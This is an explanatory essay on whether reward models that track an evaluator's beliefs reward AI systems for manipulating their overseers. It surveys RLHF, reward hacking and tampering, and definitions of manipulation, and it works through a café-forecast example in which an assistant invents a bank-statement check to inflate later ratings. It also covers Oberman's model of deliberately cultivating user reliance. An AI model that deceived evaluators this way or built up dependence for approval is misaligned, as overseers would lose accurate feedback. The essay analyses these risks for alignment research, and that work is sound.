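# Does modelling an overseer's changing beliefs make the overseer a target for manipulation?

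## Background: evaluators, reward models and the difference between informing and manipulating

In AI training, an overseer is the person or model whose judgements of a system's behaviour steer what that system learns. Technical writing more often calls this an evaluator. Developers began using evaluators because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one, and large numbers of such judgements can be turned into a training signal. A well-known weakness of this method is that a system can learn to earn approval either by doing good work or by influencing the evaluator's judgement in other ways. Some reward models, the programs that stand in for evaluators during training, also estimate how an evaluator's impressions build up over an interaction. That estimate might make the weakness worse, because it assigns a value to a favourable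 impression, but it might also help fix it by showing where a judgement rested on a mistake.

### How training on feedback works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. In RLHF, the rewards derive from people's judgements. Suppose a café owner spends an hour and some thirty messages building a cash-flow forecast for the coming year with an assistant, and rates its replies.

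The assistant's policy is how it chooses its next message, given the conversation so far. The owner, as evaluator, judges the replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several ways of recording the judgement: a thumb up or down, a score from one to five or, most commonly, a choice between candidate replies on a graded scale. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements across many people and conversations. It gives each reply a single number, r. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an evaluator prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). An evaluator should therefore prefer a reply that scores two points higher about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

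In the last stage, developers optimise the policy against that number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as the expected value of r, minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from a reference model. A larger β penalises drift more heavily. No café owner takes part in this stage. Influencing readers raises the reward only if the reward model predicts high ratings from readers who have been through that sort of conversation, so the form of the reward model strongly affects which kinds of influence are rewarded.

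Long conversations complicate the rating. Lambert explains that developers normally collect a preference only on the final reply, though sometimes they collect one on every reply and continue the conversation from the chosen one. Whoever judges the thirtieth message has read the previous twenty-nine and judges it with whatever trust, irritation or misunderstanding they created. Lambert also lists an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompts should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement at the expense of truth. Preference data also show a "prefix bias", in which the opening of a reply disproportionately influences the rating.

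The evaluator may also be another language model, which costs far less than a person. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Bias is the bigger problem under optimisation because noise tends to average out over many ratings, while an evaluator with a consistent bias rewards the policy every time the policy exploits it.

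### Reward hacking, reward tampering and belief tampering

A reward model is only a proxy for what developers want. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as optimisation moving a policy towards outputs that score higher on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares this to "teaching to the test". In the café case, the reward model may have learned to give long, neatly formatted replies higher scores because evaluators tend to like them. The policy then pads its replies with headings and caveats, which raises its score without improving the forecast.

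Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term reward tampering only for cases in which the agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward, which padding does not do. In their example, a small grid world, an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Some tiles represent the settings of the reward function, and the agent can step on them to change the value of a rock from −1 to +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by setting rocks and diamonds both to +1 and then collecting everything. The café equivalent would be an assistant with file access that edits the log of the owner's ratings before the next round of training. Textbook reinforcement learning does not account for this because, as *REALab* (2020) points out, it assumes that agents cannot influence their feedback.

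Usage varies, and Wang and colleagues list reward tampering among the terms closely related to, or synonymous with, reward hacking. Treating tampering as one kind of hacking is more useful because the remedies differ. A better description of the task does not protect a log that the agent can edit.

Belief tampering is reward tampering that works through the evaluator's beliefs. In message four, say, the assistant reports that it has checked the forecast against the café's bank statements. It has not. The owner reads the next twenty-six messages with more confidence than they deserve and rates them accordingly, and no file has changed. The mechanism is simple enough: an evaluator who sees only part of what happened has to rate what they believe happened, which is how *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models human feedback. Everitt and colleagues mention a real case from robotics. An agent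 that was supposed to grab an object instead placed its hand so that, to a non-expert observer, it appeared to be holding it. (The phrase belief tampering has a second use in the literature, for an agent that alters its own beliefs about how much reward is coming. The beliefs at issue with overseers are the evaluator's.)

The three café cases differ in what a second reader would find. With the padded replies, a newcomer with the same tastes as the owner would probably rate them as highly as the owner did. With the edited log, the recorded ratings would not match the owner's real ones. With the invented bank check, the log would accurately record the owner's sincere ratings, and the second reader would rate the replies lower only if they knew that nobody had opened the bank statements.

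### When influence is a fault

Suppose that in message four the assistant had instead explained, correctly, why a tax bill falls due in the café's quietest month. That too would change the owner's beliefs. The owner would follow the later replies better and probably rate them higher, with good reason. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. The system has, by design, an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless if it did not pursue it, so a rule against all influence would forbid teaching.

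Truthfulness doesn't separate informing from manipulating either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells another person about real, recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion supplies facts and reasons and succeeds only if they withstand the target's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This definition is sensible but hard to apply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

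Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by whether they rely on incentive, intent, covertness or harm. An incentive exists when a behaviour raises the reward that the system receives in training. Outsiders who know the whole training setup can look for one without examining the model's internals. They usually use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions through facts about the world to its reward. If a path from decision to reward runs through the evaluator's beliefs, training may reward changing those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues caution that such a path shows only that the incentive may exist, although its absence rules the incentive out. A system may also fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training to find the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues observe that no recommender system can addict a user in one step,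 but one that optimises over many steps could try. Similarly, a system has more opportunity to manipulate someone over thirty messages than in one.

Intent, in their account, means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident. It is also the hardest property to establish from outside, because the formal definitions call for the agent's own model of the world and its own goals. There are partial substitutes:

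- The benchmark *CogManip* (2026) compares a model's private reasoning with what it tells the user. It counts a reply as fabrication if the reasoning contains no solid evidence and the reply nevertheless gives specific figures or sources. The test needs access to the reasoning.
- A behavioural measure in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* looks at whether a model's conduct shifts when its belief about the grader's preferences shifts. The essay warns that written reasoning may discuss the grader without revealing why the model tries to please it.
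- Lawyers can sidestep the machine's inner workings. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intent from the designers, the product's purpose, the user or the foreseeable effects.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, while someone who knows and does not assent is being coerced. Researchers can ask people what they noticed, but the answers are unreliable because people misunderstand how these systems work and the question itself can prompt a yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises a different problem, which is that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation even though the target may be fully aware of them.

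A system harms a person if the person would have been better off had the system acted otherwise. An experiment can make this comparison with a control group, but someone still has to choose the baseline and decide what counts as better. If the baseline were the person's initial state, every lesson and news report would count as harmful.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants first rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then read information cards, while others had at least five exchanges with a model instructed to argue for one side, in some cases with specific manipulative techniques. Everyone then restated the belief and faced choices with real consequences. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages and measured how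 people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict success in changing them. The researchers called their measure of change "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy because fair arguments may have caused part of the change. An outside observer can therefore establish that a conversation changed someone and that it contained manipulative cues, without knowing whether the cues caused the change.

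Whether an assistant informs or manipulates an evaluator can be judged against the rating the evaluator would have given with an accurate picture of what the assistant did. This standard is easier to use than those available for voters or patients. The explanation of the tax bill moves the owner's ratings towards that accurate rating, and the invented bank check moves them away from it. Acting at one step so that the evaluator rates later steps higher than their quality warrants can be called impression shaping. The standard works best where someone can check the quality later, for example by comparing the forecast with the year's accounts.

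When influence changes what people want, a fuller picture of the facts may not settle whether the earlier or the later person should do the rating. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than nagging does, and she ends up truly content with fast food, which would have horrified her earlier self.

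### What modelling the evaluator could add or remove

All of these problems can arise without anyone modelling the evaluator. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that training methods which treat preferences as fixed can still reward a system for changing them. In their simplest example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes such material and rates the first exposure at minus 100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at plus 100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings always exposes him. The reward signal consists only of Bob's ratings as they come in, with no model of his mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists manipulation of the human teacher and exploitation of errors in human judgement among the debated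 pitfalls of RLHF in general.

So if a policy manipulates its evaluator after training against a model of the evaluator's beliefs, that alone does not show that modelling beliefs caused the manipulation. The comparison has to hold the evaluator, the task and the training method fixed, and change only the reward model. A memoryless reward model scores each reply alone and adds up the scores. A state-tracking reward model also bases each score on an estimate of the evaluator's state, meaning the impressions, beliefs, trust or mood that the evaluator carries from one step to the next. The question is whether switching from the memoryless model to the state-tracking one raises, lowers or does not change the reward for shaping impressions.

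The answer may depend on how developers use the estimate of the owner's beliefs. If they use it to predict approval, the trust that the owner formed at message four raises the predicted rating of message thirty, and the policy is rewarded for having created that trust. They can instead use it for belief correction, which builds on the proposal in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) to interpret feedback in light of what the evaluator believed. In that case, they infer what the owner values from the owner's ratings and beliefs, and then reward the policy for what it actually did.

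## Reward models that carry the evaluator's state from step to step

Suppose the café owner gives the whole forecasting session a single mark at the end. To train on that mark, a developer has to decide how it relates to the individual replies. The standard, memoryless assumption is that the session's value, G, is the sum of R(s, a) over all steps, where s is the situation at a step, a is what the system did, and R is the score. When evaluators compare two sequences instead of marking one, the standard method puts the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference Transformer* that this method assumes that the score for a step depends on that step alone and that every step counts equally.

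Both assumptions are doubtful, because evaluators carry impressions from one step to the next and, as Kim and colleagues add, are especially sensitive to remarkable moments. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) calls the independence assumption psychologically unrealistic, given the limits of human memory, and technically naive, because developers find it hard to fit everything relevant into the description of a single moment. The technical complaint applies even to a perfectly rational evaluator. For example, if a robot serves dessert before the main course, no single frame of the video shows the mistake.

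### A hidden state in the formula

Early and colleagues replace the simple sum with this one:

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The new term, h, is a hidden state. It starts at a fixed value, and at every step the function δ combines the old hidden state with what just happened to produce a new one. Because h is updated before the action is scored, an action affects its own score both directly and through h, and it can also affect every later score through h. In the café example, h could be the owner's trust, δ the rule by which a reported check of the bank statements raises that trust, and R the rating the owner gives a reply at that level of trust.

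The hidden state h may be a feature of the environment that the evaluator can see but the description s leaves out, or it may be a psychological feature of the evaluator. Early and colleagues find the psychological reading more interesting, and suggest that h could hold the evaluator's mood, a preference about the order of events, or a bias in how the evaluator combines impressions into a rating. They regard the choice of reading as a matter of taste, since the mathematics is the same. The distinction doesn't matter for fitting ratings, but it does matter for manipulation. A reward model that fits the ratings well may have learned a fact about the café's accounts or the owner's misplaced confidence in them, and one can't tell which from the fit alone.

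Earlier researchers had modelled special cases, such as a rater whose memory favours recent steps. Early and colleagues let a neural network learn δ from data. Each training example is a sequence of behaviour labelled only with its total return, and nobody labels the individual steps or the hidden state. Training fits R, δ and the starting value to minimise the squared error between the predicted and given totals. This has the same form as multiple instance learning, an established problem in which a label belongs to a whole bag of items and the learner must work out what each item contributed.

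For the hidden state they use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence in order and carries a list of numbers forward, updating it at each step. They compare three versions with a memoryless baseline:

- The embedding-space LSTM predicts the total from the final list of numbers. To get a reward for one step, the researchers take the difference between the predicted totals with and without that step.
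- The instance-space LSTM predicts a reward at every step and adds them up, so training adjusts the step rewards directly.
- The skip-connection LSTM does the same but also passes the features of the current step straight to the part that predicts the reward. The carried numbers then only have to represent what happened before.

### The Charger task and the other tests

Four of the five test tasks take place in a small square, where an agent has 100 steps to earn reward in a treasure zone. The description of each step contains only the agent's position. In Timer, the agent loses a point for each step in the zone during the first 50 steps and gains a point for each step there afterwards. In Moving, the zone slides from side to side. In Key, the zone gives reward only after the agent has collected a key elsewhere. In the fifth task, Lunar Lander, a landing craft must rest on a pad for 50 steps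 and then take off and hover.

Charger is the task that most resembles building up an impression. Each step in a charging zone raises the agent's charge by 0.02, up to a maximum of 1, but gives no reward. Each step in the treasure zone then gives a reward equal to the charge. If the trip between the zones takes about four steps, an agent that charges for k steps, where k is at most 50, earns about 0.02k × (96 − k). Ten steps of charging give a total of about 17, and 48 steps give about 46. The best plan therefore spends almost half the time on steps that give no reward. Among the routes that Early and colleagues designed by hand, a well-judged one earned 44.2, one that charged too little earned 33.6, and one that kept charging past the maximum earned 30.

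A memoryless reward model cannot represent this, because it gives a position in the treasure zone the same value whatever the battery's charge. If h stood for an evaluator's trust instead of the charge, the same formula would describe an assistant whose early replies earn reward only by raising the ratings of later ones.

The table shows the mean squared error of each model's predicted totals on sequences not used in training. Lower is better. The Lunar Lander figures are on a different scale and are averages over the best five of ten models.

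| Reward model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless baseline | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

On Charger, the skip-connection LSTM cuts the baseline's error by a factor of about 60. It also predicts the rewards of individual steps best on all five tasks, though only slightly better in Lunar Lander. Step rewards matter more than totals for training a policy, and the embedding-space LSTM often predicts them badly. On Timer, its step-reward error was 101.8, against 0.217 for the baseline. When the researchers trained agents on the learned rewards, those using the skip-connection model came closest in performance to agents that had the true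 rewards and true hidden states. In Timer and Lunar Lander they outperformed those agents, perhaps because the learned hidden states were easier to use than the true ones.

A known formula, rather than human raters, produced every label in these experiments, which is common practice because human ratings are expensive. Early and colleagues acknowledge that people find it easier to compare sequences than to state exact totals, that they can label only a small share of the data, and that their labels contain errors. The experiments test only the effect of errors, which the researchers imitated by swapping labels between sequences. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the skip-connection model did as badly as the baseline did with clean ones. They also limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew in advance that two would be enough.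 The results therefore show that an LSTM can recover a simple hidden state from totals when one exists, but they are not evidence that human evaluators have such a state.

Kim and colleagues later tried an LSTM reward model of this kind on real human preferences. Agents trained on its rewards scored higher on average than agents trained on a memoryless model in maze navigation (24.3 against 20.2) and simulated locomotion (71.0 against 62.4), but lower in robotic manipulation (68.7 against 72.8).

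### An agent that sees the state of a spectator

Early and colleagues train an agent on rewards from their reward model, and they add the model's current estimate of the hidden state to what the agent observes. They do this because an agent that knows only its position in the Charger task can't tell whether to head for the treasure or keep charging. Agents that received the true rewards without the hidden state performed poorly.

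Giving the agent the hidden state is harmless if that state is a battery level, but if it is an estimate of an evaluator's trust, the agent can track how well each action has worked on the evaluator and learn to save certain actions for moments when trust is high. The hidden state can also be quite easy to interpret. The researchers could recover the battery's charge level from the two numbers that their LSTM carried forward. Withholding the estimate would not fully solve the problem, because a policy that can read the whole conversation, as a language model does, may be able to infer the evaluator's state.

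The formula also assumes that the evaluator's hidden state depends on what has happened but doesn't affect what happens next in the environment. Early and colleagues write that the evaluator's part of the system "spectates". This assumption fits someone who watches a clip or reads a finished transcript, but not the café owner, whose trust at message ten affects what they ask at message eleven and which accounts they are willing to share.

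Changing a spectator's hidden state can change how they score the steps, but it cannot help the system do the task. A participant's trust can improve the result, because a café owner who shares the accounts will get a better forecast. If ratings rise after trust does, the increase is then partly earned, which makes impression shaping harder to detect. Even a spectator's state may belong in the score, though. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's owner has a mood that varies from day to day, and so does the evening meal the owner would prefer. A good robot should take that mood into account.

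In another example, which comes closer to manipulation, Early and colleagues imagine a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. Psychologists have found that people rating an experience give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end, which is known as the peak-end rule. The planner could learn this bias and favour key moments in the schedule and budget "in order to maximise future customers' star ratings". It might, for instance, spend less on the middle of the week to pay for a splendid last evening.

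In a footnote, Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximise the reward with the bias included or removed. A planner that included the bias would concentrate on the peak and the end of a holiday, while one that removed it would aim for a holiday that is good throughout. They connect the choice to the differences between what people want and what they would like to want, and between how an experience feels at the time and how people remember it. They leave the answer to others, but insist that the reward model must include the bias either way. They are right about this, because a developer can't subtract a bias that the model has not captured. But the developer can then use the same fitted model either to predict approval or to correct it, and the formula does not determine which.

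The holiday is also one of the milder cases, because customers do get the splendid evening and some may sincerely prefer a holiday they will remember fondly. The owner who wrongly believes a bank check took place would hardly defend their rating in the same way.

### What a guarantee of the best policy covers

*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studies how quickly a system can learn a good policy when feedback depends on a person's internal state. In its guiding example, a person reads text as a language model writes it. The internal state, u, could be an emotion such as amusement or frustration, or a number from 0 to 1 for the reader's confidence that the text is heading towards a coherent response. A "state generator" gives the probability of each internal state given everything that has happened so far, including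 the reader's earlier internal states. The reader's satisfaction at each step is r(s, u, a), a function of the state s, the internal state u and the action a.

The learner observes neither u nor r. It receives feedback that depends on satisfaction, such as a thumbs up that becomes more likely as satisfaction rises. This feedback can arrive at several points during the interaction, and Kausik and colleagues call it intermediate feedback. They also consider the case where a person compares two sequences. Their general definition is looser than Early and colleagues' formula, because the internal state can be random and can depend on the whole history in any way. To prove their theorems, they assume that the history fully determines the internal state, though the learner doesn't know how. Here too, the internal state has no effect on which situation comes next.

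The main theorems concern regret, which for one episode is the total satisfaction expected from the best possible policy minus the total expected from the policy the learner used. Kausik and colleagues prove that, for one of their algorithms, the regret summed over T episodes very probably grows no faster than roughly the square root of T. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the guaranteed average by a factor of about ten. A naive method that treats every possible history as a separate situation would have to learn about exponentially more situations as episodes get longer. Their algorithm avoids this exponential growth when it learns how the environment behaves, but learning the ratings can still take many episodes if many different rating rules are possible.

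Intermediate feedback can greatly reduce regret. The paper's example is a combination lock that may click faintly after each digit if all the digits so far are correct. A suitable algorithm can use the clicks to solve the lock one digit at a time. If feedback comes only at the end, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(Aᴴ × T), where A is the number of options per digit and H is the number of digits. For six digits with ten options each, Aᴴ is a million.

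Kausik and colleagues also argue that ignoring internal states can be bad for alignment. They construct a case in which a sequence earns 1 if the agent repeats one action until a certain situation appears and then switches permanently to another, and otherwise earns 0. A policy that uses the history so far always earns 1, while one that uses only the time and the current situation averages at most 3/4, however long it trains. This result is about policies without memory, so it doesn't apply to a language model that reads the conversation before it replies.

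But "alignment" has a narrow meaning in that argument. The best policy is defined as the one with the highest expected satisfaction, and satisfaction depends on u. Suppose that an honest explanation raises the café owner's confidence a little and an invented bank check raises it a lot. If greater confidence means greater satisfaction with every later reply, the best policy may well include the invention, and an algorithm with low regret will tend to find it. The proofs would hold whether u stood for the owner's understanding or their gullibility. A stronger guarantee would only bring the learner to the highest attainable satisfaction sooner, and would not ensure that the satisfaction rests on accurate beliefs.

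### The same dependence without a named state

A reward model can behave as if it tracks the evaluator's state without having an explicit variable h for it. If the history fully determines that state, the score can be computed directly from the history. Kausik and colleagues do this by combining the internal state and the reward into one function of the history. A reward model that reads the whole conversation before scoring a reply could learn the same function. It might give identical advice a higher score after a warm opening than after a tense one, without containing any part that a developer could label "trust".

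The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues works this way in simulated control tasks. It computes each step's reward from all the steps up to that point, then weights the step by its importance in the whole sequence. Agents trained on its rewards averaged 49.4 in the mazes, 83.7 in locomotion and 74.7 in manipulation, ahead of both the memoryless model and the LSTM in every group. The gains show that history helped to predict these evaluators' preferences or to train the agents, but the model may not have learned anything about the evaluators' psychology, since the history also contains facts about how the task was going.

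With explicit tracking, the reward model has a separate estimate of the evaluator's state, which developers can inspect, pass to the agent, or try to correct for. With implicit tracking, the same information is spread through a network whose only visible output is a score. A developer who doesn't model beliefs explicitly may therefore still have a reward model that tracks the evaluator's state, and the incentive to influence the evaluator can be the same.

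What a transcript-reading model learns depends on its training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *MUSIC* that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single exchanges, or of longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so if both replies follow the same conversation and trust adds two points to each, the comparison contains no information about those points. Last-reply comparisons can therefore only teach a model that trust helps some replies more than others. A general bonus for trust can show up in star ratings, or in comparisons between conversations that diverged earlier.

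Li and colleagues created comparisons that diverge earlier. They had one language model play the user and another the assistant for up to five further turns. In one branch the assistant answered normally, and in the other a hidden change to its instructions made each answer somewhat worse. They added about 31,000 such pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model that gives a whole conversation one score. When this model chose among candidate replies at each turn, Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the resulting conversations to those produced using a reward model trained without the added pairs. The researchers intended the added pairs to teach consistency and instruction-following. In principle, a reward model could also learn from them that a good start raises the value of everything after it.

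The policy also needs an opportunity to manipulate the evaluator. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers typically train policies on one reply at a time. The earlier messages come from a dataset, so the policy cannot change them to improve its later scores.

Baldo and colleagues removed this limit in an experiment on clinical counselling. Their policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored each reply given the conversation so far. The average score determined the training signal for all the replies, so an early reply could earn credit for raising the scores of later ones.

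They had some hope that longer conversations would help. In earlier training on single replies, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" had risen from almost none to about 60 per cent. A reward model with access to earlier replies might start to penalise such repetition, so memory can discourage bad behaviour as well as encourage it. But the reward model's scores kept rising while an external measure of counselling quality first improved and then declined. Some of the bad habits they found were the same as before, such as asking several questions in one reply. They did not test whether the policy had learned to win the patient's trust early to raise later scores, so the experiment shows that reward hacking persists in longer conversations but not that impression shaping occurs in them.

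### How common explicit tracking is

Published examples of explicit tracking are mostly about emotional conversation, where developers want to improve the user's state. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a simulated user who has a persona, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes its next message to fit the new emotion. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the conversation. The user's state is therefore the rating itself, whereas in the formula of Early and colleagues the evaluator's state only influences the rating.

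Training raised a small model's score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The share of conversations in which the simulated user ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. By default, the same model played the user in training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect that simulator's particular preferences. Wang, Ma and colleagues say their reward protects against reward hacking because each change in the score comes with a readable explanation. The explanations make the scores easier to audit, but a policy can still get a higher score by telling the simulated user something pleasing but untrue.

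After every reply, *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks one number for how upset the simulated user is and another for how willing the user is to engage with the model or trust it. The final reward depends on how far both numbers have moved from their starting values towards a realistic target. During training, the model also receives credit after each turn for calming the user and improving the relationship. On a scale where 0 means no overall change and 100 means the user reached the target, training raised a small model's score from −22.4 to +22.4. Without the turn-by-turn credit, it reached only −4.9. The trained model scored +16.6 when a different model played the user, so most of the gain carried over.

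The policy in this work sees the conversation but not the two numbers. The final score stops rising once the user reaches the target, which removes some of the reward for winning excessive trust. Zhu and colleagues also include scenarios in which the user puts pressure on the model and the right response is to stay firm but warm, and none of the 15 models they evaluated left the user better off in these. Still, neither number measures whether the user's trust is deserved. That may be acceptable in a conversation meant to provide comfort, but the same reward would be dangerous for an assistant that prepares financial forecasts.

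Two other projects use similar signals, rewarding a reply for its effect on someone's state. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) has a simulated user express an emotion after each reply, and rewards the reply according to how much better that emotion is than those expressed after alternative replies. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how a distressed person would feel over several future turns, and the reply with the better estimate becomes the preferred example for training.

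User simulators more often leave the user's state implicit. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) gives its simulator a general goal and lets it continue the conversation from there. *MUSE* (2026) trains a simulator with a reward model that scores each of the simulated user's messages against a profile and the conversation so far, then averages the scores. *TRACER* (2026) comes closer to tracking the state explicitly, because its simulated user produces an "intent score" with every reply until the user converts, drops out or runs out of turns. It trains the simulator and keeps the assistant fixed, so no assistant is rewarded for raising the score. But a developer who later used such a simulator to train an assistant could use the score as a reward.

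These examples are not a systematic count, but they suggest that explicitly tracking the evaluator's state is still a specialised technique, while reward models that read the conversation so far are common. Single-reply training and last-reply comparisons currently limit what such models can learn about carry-over and what a policy can gain from it. Both limits may be loosening. *TurnWise* (2026) finds that training on synthetic multi-turn conversations significantly improves open models' performance in longer exchanges, and recommends that developers pay more attention to such data.

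## When training pays for shaping impressions early

Suppose the café owner's session has only four messages, and a state-tracking reward model predicts a rating for each one. The predicted rating is the average of the message's apparent quality and the owner's impression of the assistant before reading it. The impression starts at 0.5. After the first message it equals that message's apparent quality, and after each later message it moves 20 per cent of the way towards that message's apparent quality. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to real evaluators.

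One policy is honest, and each of its messages has an apparent and true quality of 0.7. The other policy shapes impressions with its first message, which claims that the assistant has checked the forecast against the bank statements. This claim raises the message's apparent quality to 1.0, but its true quality is only 0.3. The policy's three later messages have an apparent and true quality of 0.6.

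| Message | Honest: impression before | Honest: predicted rating | Shaping: apparent quality | Shaping: impression before | Shaping: predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Total | | 2.70 | 2.8 | | 3.04 |

The shaping policy gets a higher predicted total than the honest policy (3.04 against 2.70), although its total true quality is lower (2.1 against 2.8). A memoryless reward model that scores apparent quality gives both policies 2.8, so in this example tracking the owner's state creates the preference for shaping.

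Under the state-tracking model, training can reward shaping impressions early because a stronger first message raises its own rating and those of all three messages that follow. An extra 0.1 of apparent quality in message one adds 0.172 to the predicted total, while the same 0.1 in message four adds only 0.05. A policy that makes a strong first impression can therefore do much weaker work afterwards and still outscore the honest policy, until its later messages fall to about 0.41. Under the memoryless model, it scores lower than the honest policy as soon as they fall below 0.6.

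The memoryless model is also vulnerable, because it scores the false claim as if it were true. If the shaping policy's later messages had been as good as the honest policy's, the model would have scored the shaping policy higher, at 3.1 to 2.8. The state-tracking model rewards any strong start, even when an assistant honestly does its best work first.

### Oberman's model of cultivated reliance

The example fixes the length of the conversation and the size of the lie. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) works out more generally when early effort to gain influence is worthwhile. The paper is mostly about how much control people lose by coming to rely on an AI that can only give advice, but one part covers when a system that maximises approval would deliberately build up that reliance.

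Reliance, ε, is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It runs from 0 to 1 and changes each round:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. (In the formula of Early and colleagues, δ is an update rule, not a number.) The factor 1 − ε is how much further reliance can grow, so the same message adds less when the person already relies heavily on the system.

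In each round the system either answers or cultivates. An answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message, such as flattery that encourages dependence, builds reliance at rate η. The person's approval is q + αε, where q is approval of the content, ε is reliance, and α is how much approval rises per unit of reliance. Oberman reasons that people who already defer to a system second-guess the same answer less and rate it higher. A cultivating message is slightly less useful than an answer, which lowers q by c.

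The system therefore gives up c now for more approval later. How much it values later approval depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a reward for each round of delay. One cultivating message raises the next round's reliance by η(1 − ε), and hence its approval by αη(1 − ε). If the system only answers from then on, fading shrinks this bonus by a factor of 1 − δ each round, and discounting shrinks it by γ. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the bonus adds up to

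αη(1 − ε)γ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

Cultivating pays when this sum exceeds c. The sum is largest when the person doesn't yet rely on the system at all. Setting ε to 0 and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

At or below this threshold, the best policy never cultivates. Above it, cultivating pays at first but uses up headroom, and at some level of reliance the gain no longer covers the cost. That stopping level is

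1 − c(1 − γ(1 − δ)) / (αηγ)

Oberman proves that, if reliance does not fade, the best policy above the threshold is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches the stopping level, and then to answer in every round after that. Cultivation comes first because sending a cultivating message one round earlier lets the system collect the bonus for one more round, and below the stopping level this outweighs taking the loss from the message sooner. Oberman compares this to firms that sell cheaply to win customers who will find it costly to switch, and later raise their prices.

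The person's reliance stays where it is after stopping, so stopping does not restore their independence. The stopping level rises with patience and approaches 1, meaning complete reliance, as γ approaches 1.

For reliance that fades, Oberman has no general proof but computed the best policy for four sets of numbers. Depending on the numbers, the system either alternates between cultivating and answering, to keep reliance near some level, or keeps cultivating forever. The "invest early, then stop" result therefore covers only reliance that lasts.

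### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

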